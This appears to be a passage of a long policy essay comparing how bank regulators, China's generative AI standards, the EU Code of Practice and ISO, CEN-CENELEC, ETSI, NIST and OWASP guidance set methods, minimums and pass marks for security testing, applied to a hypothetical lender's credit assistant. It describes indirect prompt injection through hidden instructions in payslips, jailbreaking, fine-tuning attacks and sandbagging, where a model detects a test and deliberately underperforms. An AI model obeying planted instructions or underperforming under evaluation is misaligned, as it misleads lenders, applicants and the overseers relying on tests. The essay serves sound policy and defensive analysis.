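An EU test begins with a notice from the authority. The institution forms a control team, a small group of employees who manage the test and keep it secret from their colleagues, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. Within six months of the notice, the institution must submit a scope document that lists all its critical or important functions and explains any omissions from the test. Its management body approves the document, and then the authority does. In CBEST, the regulator first names the services to test, and the institution then proposes the systems that support them.

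This addresses a problem the card industry had, where companies saved money by declaring systems out of scope. A bank could still describe its systems misleadingly, but only in a document that its directors approve and its regulator reads.

The EU regulation also sets minimum experience for the testers. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their firm must supply five references. The authority can block the contract if it thinks the testers fall short. In exceptional circumstances an institution can hire people who do not meet the criteria, provided it records how it will manage the extra risk. Institutions can also use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must use external testers for every third test. Under DORA, the most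 significant banks can use only external testers. CBEST relies on accreditation instead. Testing firms need the Bank of England's approval, which requires them to employ people who have passed examinations set by the industry body CREST.

Before the test attack begins, a threat intelligence provider studies the institution as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed software and revealing posts by employees, and works out who might attack and how. This typically takes about four weeks in the EU scheme, while CBEST allows about ten for the whole intelligence phase. The leader of the EU control team then picks at least three scenarios. The intelligence report must include one scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. At most one of the chosen scenarios can rest on an imagined future threat instead of evidence about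 real attackers. That exception would matter for AI, since the most worrying attack on a new kind of system may be one that no criminal has tried yet. The authority must approve the intelligence report and then the testers' detailed plan.

The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks and takes place on the institution's live systems. The testers try to reach agreed objectives, called "flags", inside those systems and report at least weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test later stages of the attack. Real intruders may spend months getting past the outer defences, and a test without leg-ups could use up its whole budget there without testing anything behind them. The testers must list every leg-up in their report, so a reader can tell which flags they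 reached unaided.

The phase ends only when the control team, the testers, the intelligence provider and the test managers agree to end it. This rule is stricter than the one in the card industry's example, where the tester could stop at the first database. CBEST sets no minimum length. Its guide estimates about 14 weeks for planning, attack and review together, but warns institutions not to treat this as a fixed plan if the scope calls for more time.

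Once the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders what has been happening. The EU testers have four weeks to report what they did, including the flags they missed and the techniques that failed. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, testers and defenders replay it and compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. They also work together on weaknesses the test exposed and, where relevant, on anything the testers could not try. At the equivalent stage of CBEST, the testers say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources. Testers of AI systems could usefully do the same, because readers cannot tell from a list of failed attacks whether the defences were strong or the testers had too little time or resources.

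The institution must then plan its repairs. Under EU rules, the plan must give the root cause of each finding, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. It is due eight weeks after the authority confirms that the test reports are complete. British regulators follow the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if the plan requires it.

Finally, the EU authority issues an attestation, which allows authorities in other member states to recognise the test. It must give the dates, the functions covered, the length of the attack phase in days, whether the testers were internal, and a list of the papers the authority examined. It does not have to state how many flags the testers captured, so a bank whose testers captured every flag can receive the same attestation as a bank that kept its testers out. The Bank of England likewise describes CBEST as "not a pass/fail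 test".

### What supervised tests find and what they cost

As with card payments, an institution that fears expensive repairs has a reason to want a weak test. It has another here because its supervisors also read the results. The CBEST guide gives examples of how an institution might cheat, such as leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning its security staff or pressing the testers for a positive report. Testing firms must tell the regulator if they suspect any of this. Some may hesitate to report a paying client, though they risk losing their accreditation if they don't. The EU regulation tries to reduce the incentive to cheat by encouraging authorities not to let test managers supervise the same institution during the test, whereas CBEST teams include supervisors.

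The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, which recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per institution. Many of the weaknesses that testers exploited were elementary, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was contacting them. These institutions are important to the financial system and regulators already oversaw their security, so routine compliance had evidently left large gaps.

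The institutions had also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and those ratings exceeded their targets in every area. The ratings do not contradict the test results, because collecting information about attackers is a different skill from keeping them out. But a regulator who saw only the ratings would have had little reason to suspect that passwords were stored in spreadsheets.

The 469 successes are hard to interpret further because the report omits the number of failed attempts. The regulators first published this kind of analysis in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The findings are weak evidence about whether a decade of CBEST has made banks safer, though they are good evidence that skilled people with months to work will get into large banks.

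Supervised tests also take a lot of staff time. A CBEST project lasts nine to twelve months on average. Under the EU minimum, three testers working full time for 12 weeks would use 36 person-weeks. That excludes the intelligence provider, the control team, the defenders' share of the review and the authority's staff, who must include a test manager and at least one alternate for each test. British regulators introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring threat-led testing to a wider range of institutions. An AI regulator could probably supervise the few developers of the most capable models this closely, but not every lender that builds an assistant on one.

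### Rules that set the interval and little else

New York's Department of Financial Services has had a cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, since 2017, covering banks, insurers and other companies it licenses, with exemptions for small ones. Section 500.5, as amended in 2023, requires a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the company's systems, by a qualified internal or external party. Companies must also scan for vulnerabilities, at a frequency based on their own risk assessments, and fix what they find in good time.

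The regulation defines a penetration test as an attempt to defeat a system's security features. It does not set a minimum length, prescribe a method or explain what makes a tester qualified. But it makes senior people answerable by requiring the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to certify each year that the company materially complied, or acknowledge that it did not.

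The FTC's Safeguards Rule applies to financial companies outside the banking system, including mortgage brokers and consumer lenders. Since June 2023 it has required a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months, unless the company has effective continuous monitoring of its systems. New York once allowed the same alternative but removed it in the 2023 amendment. The FTC rule exempts companies from these testing duties if they hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers. If the hypothetical lender is not a bank and holds information on at least that many consumers, the testing duties will cover its Colorado business.

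Both rules resemble the card standard's original one-sentence duty but add a definition. They were easy to write and do not date quickly, since they don't depend on a particular technology. They also let the lender run a poor test. It could hire someone to attack its web server each year, ignore the assistant and still hold a genuine penetration test report. The FTC rule ties each year's test to the company's own risk assessment, so an examiner who objected to the test would have to start by asking why the lender had not listed hidden instructions in payslips as a risk. That is much harder than proving that a company ran no test at all.

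### China's numerical pass marks

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the criteria in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, says the document establishes a clear standard for the assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept the earlier document's main figures.

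| What the provider checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain unsafe content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
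| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 2,000 questions must cover 31 risks, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, promoting terrorism, discriminating by age and disclosing trade secrets. Much of the list amounts to political censorship, but the method would work with a different list. People judge the answers to one sample of 1,000 questions, and software checks the answers to another using keywords and classification models (programs trained to sort text into categories). At least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass. The provider should refresh the questions at least once a month.

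The two tests of refusal are both needed because a model that refused every question would produce no unsafe content, and so could pass on safety alone while being useless. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals, tested with questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and health, prevents this. The lender would need a similar pair of limits, because its assistant could resist every hidden instruction by rejecting every payslip.

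A 90% pass mark, which allows 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000, is probably less lax than it sounds. It applies to the model's unprocessed output, and a provider may add filters that catch some unsafe answers before a user sees them. The questions are also supposed to be ones that can provoke risky output, so ordinary users should see a lower rate of failure, though the test can't show how much lower.

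The numbers are also less binding than they look. The 2024 document requires the pass marks but only recommends the question bank sizes, and missing a recommendation does not affect the assessment's overall conclusion. In the 2025 standard, the 90% mark is in the main text, while the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The letters GB/T designate a recommended national standard, not a mandatory one. Companies still have a strong reason to meet the figures, because the 2024 document links the assessment to their filing with the authorities.

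There is little public evidence on how companies meet the figures. Under the 2024 document, a provider could assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and for its legality had to sign the report. A provider that missed a requirement could prove that another measure had the same effect, or set out a plan to comply later, and the report would conclude that it "partially met" the requirements. The document did not require providers to publish their results.

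CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that had both documents translated, surveys the standards as of December 2025 in its *Translation Snapshot*. It says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow them in the rush to develop new models. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on the companies' incentives, not on measured compliance.

### The argument over pass marks

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule allows before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while courts decide what a standard allows afterward, as with a ban on driving at excessive speed. By this definition, China's pass marks are rules, even though they appear in documents called standards, and the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" robustness is a standard.

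Kaplow's argument is mainly about cost. A rule costs more to make than a standard, because somebody has to find out the right number. A standard costs more to use, because each company has to work out what it requires, often with paid advice, and a court or regulator has to work it out again afterwards. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar from case to case, where one investigation can serve thousands of decisions, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply if they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

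This reasoning makes a good case for pass marks for public chatbots. Many companies offer similar chatbots, and a small company can read a number as easily as a large one can. An official could ask a chatbot 1,000 questions and check the result without first arguing about what "adequate" means. Pass marks also protect companies by giving them certainty. A Chinese provider whose model scores 93% on a properly built test knows it has met the mark, whereas a European provider that has tested its model under Article 55 cannot be sure it has done enough. A fixed number is also harder for a powerful company to negotiate down.

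The main weakness is that a score depends on how hard the questions are, and in China the provider writes them. The standard specifies how many questions each risk needs but not how hard they must be. It also suggests that developers use a bank of safety questions to improve the model and then test it again, but does not require a separate bank for the final assessment. A developer could therefore train its model on the test questions, score well, and learn little about how the model handles anything else.

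A single pass mark can also hide a serious failure. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on each of some risks, including breaches of privacy. A model could answer all 20 unsafely and lose only about one percentage point. The same 90% pass mark applies to promoting terrorism and to discriminating by occupation, although a single failure on terrorism could do far more harm. For the lender, a model could meet a 90% mark while recommending approval for 100 in every 1,000 doctored payslips, an error rate no lender would accept from a human clerk.

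This common criticism of rules, that they forbid some harmless things and allow some harmful ones, applies more to simple rules than to rules as such. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how precise a law is from when it gets its content. China could set a different pass mark for each of the 31 risks and still have a rule. That rule would take more work to write, and providers would need larger samples to test each risk properly.

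It is harder to keep the tests and pass marks from becoming outdated. The standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the 90%, 95% and 5% figures from the February 2024 document, although models and attack methods had changed a great deal in between. Monthly updates to the questions help, but only if the provider makes the questions harder as attackers improve. The 2025 standard does, however, let each provider choose how many times a user can enter prohibited material before the provider acts, whereas the 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day.

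Numerical rules about process can become dated too. The EU's 12-week minimum uses time to measure effort, which will become less accurate as automated tools let testers do in a day what used to take a week. The five-year experience requirement would exclude many of the people who know most about attacking language models, because the field is young.

Supervised testing falls between Kaplow's two categories. The authority settles what the test must cover before it starts, as with a rule, but does so for one institution at a time, as a court does when it applies a standard. The institution learns whether its plan is good enough before it spends most of the money, and the plan can be tailored to its systems. This takes a lot of officials' time, so it suits a few large and dissimilar institutions. Most companies that build products on AI models will have to use a method that needs less supervision.

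A pass mark would be more convincing if an outsider wrote the questions, kept them secret and replaced them regularly. Even then, it would suit a fixed set of questions better than red teaming. In red teaming, as in penetration testing, a pass mark would reward companies for hiring weak attackers. A regulator that wanted one would also have to set minimum requirements for the attackers, as the EU does for tests of banks.

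## What codes and standards say about testing AI

China wrote its pass marks into a national standard. In Europe and the United States, most of the detail on AI testing is in codes, technical standards and guides, many of them voluntary and several unfinished. These documents describe test methods in much more detail than the statutes do, but they contain few minimum figures, so a company usually has to decide for itself what result is good enough.

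### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed document on testing the most capable models is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. An online guide to the AI Act reproduces the text as *Safety & Security Chapter*, credited to the Future of Life Institute. That month, CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

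Developers can sign the Code to show compliance with Article 55, though Meta declined to sign. The chapter covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the experts who chaired its drafting assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would fall under it. The hypothetical lender is not one of them, but its supplier may well be, so the Code helps the lender only by improving its supplier's tests.

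The chapter's glossary clarifies some of what Article 55 leaves vague. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models generally accept as the best available. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't justify testing with old attacks on the grounds that its competitors still use them. But there is no official list of what is at the forefront. Developers must record why they regard a method as state of the art and, if asked, show that record to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A dispute would probably be about how good those reasons are.

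The Code has two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of computing power used in training. These evaluations can be fully automated and need not meet the quality requirements in Appendix 3. Developers must also carry out a full assessment, with evaluations that do meet those requirements, before a model goes on the market and again if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking it safe enough.

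A developer can't replace the full assessment with an automated check, but it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate" to the model's risks. Reuse is sensible after a trivial update, when repeating a month of expert testing would waste the experts' time. Because reuse is allowed, an outsider who reads about a model's red teaming should check which version the red team attacked.

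### What a full evaluation involves

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

An evaluation has internal validity if its results are accurate for the test setting. Developers can show this with large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions did not leak into the model's training data. An evaluation has external validity if its results are a good guide to what happens outside the test. Suppose the lender tries 500 doctored payslips and none works. If a software bug had stopped the assistant from reading the payslips, the result would have no internal validity. If the assistant read them properly, but they were all neat PDFs and real applicants mostly upload photographs, the result would have weak external validity.

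Reproducibility means that someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Tests that use a fixed list of prompts are easier to reproduce than red teaming, because a second red team will try different attacks. Still, a developer can save the attacks that worked, the model's settings and the scoring method, so that others can at least rerun those attacks.

The Code lists red teaming as one possible method of evaluation, alongside question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but does not require every developer to use it. Every full assessment must still include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and developers must test their safety measures under attack. The Code's examples are jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model to break its rules) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model so that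 it stops refusing).

The more the decision to release a model relies on its safety measures, the more thoroughly the developer has to attack them. If a model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous and only a filter keeps that help from users, the developer has to attack the filter thoroughly. The filter matters much less if the model lacks the knowledge to help. This seems the right way to allocate effort, but it makes the evidence that a model lacks the knowledge very important.

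That evidence can be wrong if testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art "elicitation", which means drawing out those abilities, for example with better tools, more computing time or extra training. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

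Requiring testers to be at least as skilled as the misusers sets a real minimum, but the developer decides who the misusers are when it writes its risk scenarios. For model theft, the Code requires developers to consider outside attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has no similar description of the people who might misuse a model through its ordinary interface.

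Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers' practices with the elicitation requirement. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible limits on how much text the model could generate in cybersecurity tests, and results reported over five attempts at a task in some weapons tests. Such details are useful because a model that fails once may succeed on the third try, and a real attacker can usually try again. However, such a comparison depends heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests well but publishes little will look worse than it is.

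Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers testers and their resources. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. These are examples, and when a field is new the Code accepts equivalent experience gained through study or in a related field. The Code is therefore more flexible than the EU's rules for testing banks, which require fixed years of experience.

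The Code's most concrete figure is an evaluation period of at least 20 business days, which it describes as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That is about four weeks, a third of the minimum attack phase at a large European bank. The period also has to cover designing the evaluation, fixing bugs and analysing the results, so the time spent attacking could be much shorter. The Code offers the figure as an example, so a developer that allowed ten days would not automatically break its commitment, though it would need a good explanation. The Code does not set a minimum number of testers or attempts.

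Before release, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report with the relevant results and an account of how it ran and scored each evaluation. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples are enough to show what the test looked like, but too few to check its result. If one attack in a hundred succeeded, the chance of seeing a success among five examples would be only about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and would need to in any serious review.

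### What testers can see

Testers' results also depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. Most of the access the Code lists fits these kinds fairly well, though the Code does not use the paper's labels.

| Kind of access | What the tester has | Examples from the Code |
|---|---|---|
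| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Use of the model through an ordinary interface |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal information | Scores for each possible next word (logits) |
| White-box | The model's full inner workings | Activations (signals inside the network) and gradients (how small changes would affect the output) |
| Outside-the-box | Information on how the developer built and tested the model | System prompt, training data, past test results |

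White-box access permits stronger attacks because a tester can use gradients to calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to work. Outside-the-box information, such as documentation, saves time, much as a network diagram does for a penetration tester. Casper and colleagues argue that audits need both. The case for white-box access is clearest when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because every attacker then has that access and a tester without it would underestimate the danger.

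The Code also provides for access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. When an ordinary model refuses a question about a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. A full assessment therefore needs tests of the helpful-only version, to find out what information the model can provide, and attacks on the ordinary version, to find out how hard that information is to extract.

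The Code qualifies all of this access with the words "adequate" and "as appropriate", so a developer could argue that black-box access was adequate for a particular risk, and would sometimes be right. Deep access also creates a risk, because a model without safeguards is an attractive target for theft. The Code tells developers to weigh that risk and protect the model during the evaluation.

The lender is in a much weaker position than these evaluators. It can inspect its own instructions, filters and permissions in full, but it probably has only black-box access to the underlying model. It may not see the developer's full report either, because the Code only requires developers to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

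### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Under Appendix 3.5, developers need independent outside evaluators as well as their own. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The developer should give them adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. This goes further than Recital 114 of the AI Act, which mentions external testing but does not specify when a developer needs it.

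The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Small gains that do not materially increase the risk are allowed.

A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. In the second case, it may never have faced an evaluation like those Appendix 3 describes. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but will find few such grounds if nobody has tested the model hard. I would not overstate this gap, because the most worrying new models are more capable than anything from mid-2025, so their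 developers could not use a reference that old.

The second exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also lets a developer go ahead if it finds no evaluators because it offered poor terms. The main safeguard is that the developer must justify using either exemption in its report to the AI Office.

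Outside testing continues after release. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

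### Companies write their own acceptance criteria

The Code's provisions on method matter more because Measure 4.1 leaves the developer to set the pass mark. For each of the main risks, the developer defines "tiers" based on what a model can do. One tier might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer explains which tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and adds a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

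This resembles Article 9(8), except that the Code does not expressly stop a developer from relaxing a tier after a model has crossed it. The developer would have to record the change, give its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. That would make it difficult to relax a tier unnoticed, but a developer with a plausible argument could still do so.

A company can easily produce a document with the right headings. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a free template with sections on accepting risk and on standards for evaluation, though it cautions that the template is not necessarily an ideal framework. The template has placeholders for companies to fill in, and the value of the finished document depends on what they write there.

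*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

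These grades are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct, and they depend on the graders' view that AI companies should work like the nuclear or aviation industries. A company could reasonably reply that nobody can yet reliably quantify the probability of an AI catastrophe. The 52% figure is harder to dismiss because it reflects practices that at least one competitor had already adopted. The grades are fairly strong evidence that companies tend to set vague criteria when they write their own.

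### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. They are separate from ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that companies can be certified against.

The general part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), is already out and adapts an older series on software testing to AI. Testers start by identifying a system's risks and use them to choose the types of test, the techniques and the measures of coverage, meaning how much of the system or its possible inputs the tests have exercised. Part 2 also covers documentation and includes an example of a risk assessment. The lender could use Part 2 to organise all its testing, including data quality checks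 unrelated to attackers. For red teaming, it refers readers to a later part.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* entered the work programme in April 2025 and is not yet finished. Its planned scope includes choosing objectives and types of attack, planning and carrying out a red-team assessment, and reporting the findings. It is meant to apply to every type of AI system, from chatbots to image recognition, so it will probably stay quite general. It is also planned as guidance rather than requirements, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to meet it.

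Singapore is behind a more specific part, on systems that take text prompts and generate text. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is an approved project with a working draft, not yet a published standard, although InDiplomacy (2026) reported in April that Singapore had "introduced a new international standard". Part 8 will cover both red teaming and benchmarking, which scores a system against a target fixed in advance.

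The ISO/IEC proposal for this part is unusually explicit that the standard will be a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" without quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. The committee has a decent reason for this, because the right number depends on how rare and how serious a failure is, and a figure that suited a recipe chatbot would be far too low for a medical one. But it could have supplied a formula or table that varied with the risk. As planned, one company could follow the standard with 50 prompts and another with 50,000.

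The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and attacks that reconstruct private training data. Hidden text in a payslip might be covered, since it reaches the model as part of a prompt. If the assistant reads a photograph of the payslip directly, the lender would have to adapt the method because the system no longer takes only text.

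### European standards

The most important document for the lender is prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, and this draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5), the Act's provision on resisting attacks. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, it will become a harmonised standard, and systems that meet it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. None of the ISO/IEC documents on testing creates that presumption.

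CEN-CENELEC was due to send the draft out for comment in August 2025 but did not do so until May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German listing for the draft, says the comment period ended on 15 July. Publication is planned for January 2027, and citation in the Official Journal would be a further step. Article 15 will not apply to credit assessment until December 2027, so the standard could still be ready in time, but another delay like the first would leave the lender little time to use it.

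According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal. This is the closest any of these documents comes to promising a definition of what is good enough. The testing clause covers when to test during a system's life, resistance to poisoned data, adversarial testing, confidentiality, and red teaming that combines several kinds of attack. The adversarial testing provisions cover identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assuming how much the attacker knows. A final provision covers acceptance criteria.

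The testing clause takes up about four pages. Its provision on acceptance criteria shares one page with the provisions on red teaming and model exploitation and the start of the next clause. That leaves little room for separate pass marks for a credit assistant, a medical scanner and a border-control system. It seems more likely that providers will have to set and justify their own criteria, as they must under Article 9(8). The standard would still help if it told them which factors to consider.

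One of the draft's general principles lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. Another is that no set of measures can prevent every attack. Both principles are realistic, but they make compliance harder for an inspector to measure and more open to dispute.

The draft defines "indirect prompt injection" as placing instructions in data that an AI system will later process. An applicant with a doctored payslip would be doing this, so the lender could hardly claim that the attack was too obscure to test. But the draft spends only about a page on threats specific to generative AI, while it gives detailed measures for preventing, detecting and responding to each of the older kinds of attack, such as data poisoning. A company that builds on a language model will therefore probably need other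 guidance as well.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has moved faster. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished European standard, published in December 2025 according to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*. It covers AI systems intended for actual use, but not those that academics build only for research. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, developers must run security tests before release, and organisations operating a system should test it again before deployment. The tests should include attempts to manipulate the system and to extract sensitive information. HackerOne sells red teaming, so it has an interest in reading the standard strictly.

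That division of labour fits the lender's situation, in which the supplier tests the model and the lender then has to test the finished assistant. It sets a minimum number of occasions for testing, but no minimum effort for each one. Following ETSI's standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with Article 15, because the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC.

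An earlier ETSI report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (July 2024), has a chapter on "test adequacy criteria" that uses coverage. Software testers often measure coverage as the share of a program's code that their tests have run. For a neural network, the equivalent is a measure of which internal signals the tests have activated. This produces an objective number, but the signals in a large network can combine in a vast number of ways, and an attacker needs only one that works. So high coverage is better evidence that the tests were varied than that the system is secure.

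### American and industry guidance

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary generative AI profile. It suggests actions for managing the risks of generative models, including red teaming for prompt injection and other attacks. It distinguishes four kinds of red team: members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, and people working together with AI systems. It also links the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise but sets no minimum for either.

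Another NIST report, from March 2025, classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, which could help the lender check its list of attacks for obvious gaps. A January 2025 NIST draft covers the misuse of powerful models, and a January 2026 draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models. None of them sets a pass mark, and NIST does not enforce them. The generative AI profile has the most direct legal value, because it can support the defence in Texas. But a company can comply with its suggested actions while doing each of them superficially.

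The most practical guide for the lender may be the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security. It divides testing into four areas: the model, its implementation, the wider system, and its behaviour in use. For the lender, that would mean testing whether the model obeys hidden instructions, whether filters catch them, whether the assistant can open another applicant's file, and whether loan officers notice a bad recommendation or simply approve it. Testing only the model would miss the last of these, even though the loan officer is the last person who can stop a successful attack from leading to a bad loan.

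OWASP's guide has no legal force, so companies can follow as much of it as they like. OWASP could write about prompt injection in detail partly because it did not have to agree on wording that would bind every maker of high-risk AI in Europe.

### Methods, minimums and pass marks

| Document | Stage and legal effect | Method | Minimum | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published July 2025; voluntary; can show compliance with Article 55 | Detailed | Skill of likely misusers; 20 business days as an example | Developer sets its own |
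| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025; voluntary | General AI testing | Depends on the risks | Left to the user |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In development; voluntary | Red teaming | None planned | None planned |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | In development; voluntary | Red teaming and benchmarks for text systems | No numbers, by design | No numbers, by design |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; presumption of compliance if the EU cites the final version | Security testing of high-risk systems | Several types of test | Promises "objective criteria" |
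| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025; voluntary | Outline | Tests before release and before deployment | No general figure |
| NIST generative AI profile | Published July 2024; voluntary; supports a defence in Texas | Suggested actions | None | None |
| OWASP guide | Published January 2025; no legal effect | Detailed, for applications | None | None |

The lender could build a respectable test plan from these documents. OWASP's guide would supply the areas to attack, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 would supply the structure and records. The lender could also borrow the Code's 20 business days as a starting point, although the Code addresses much larger risks. It would still have to decide how skilled a fraudster to assume, how many payslips to doctor and how many successful attacks it can tolerate.

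## Choosing the attackers, the targets and the effort

A test of an AI system can be inadequate before it starts, because its planners picked the wrong target or allowed too little time. Codes and standards leave most of this planning to the company. The company has to decide which harm to prevent, who might cause it, which parts of the system to attack, what the testers may see, how hard they should try, when they may stop and what would require them to test again. The order of these decisions matters because nobody can say how much effort is enough without knowing which attacker the testers are imitating.

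The hypothetical lender's assistant handles 10,000 applications a month, for loans that average €10,000. It reads bank statements as well as payslips. It can't issue a loan, and it should be able to open only the current applicant's file. Officers can overrule it, but they have only a few minutes for each application and usually agree with it.

### The harm

A company can define the harm as something the model does, such as following an instruction in a document, or as a consequence of it, such as a loan to someone who can't repay. A tester can score the model's behaviour in seconds. The bad loan is what costs the lender money, but it takes longer to check because it also depends on the loan officer. The lender should count both separately.

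*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that the people behind a system agree at the outset on "what they absolutely cannot allow it to do". For the lender, the two main items are that a document must not get an applicant a recommendation that their finances don't justify, and that no applicant may see another applicant's data. The lender checks separately for unequal treatment of similar applicants, which can happen without an attacker.

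Loose definitions of harm cause arguments later. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of its new model, Claude Fable 5. The model hands over to a less capable one in sensitive areas, so an outsider could count an answer as a successful attack while the developer counted it as the safeguard working. If the lender and its testers have that kind of argument about a doctored payslip after the test, they defined the harm too loosely.

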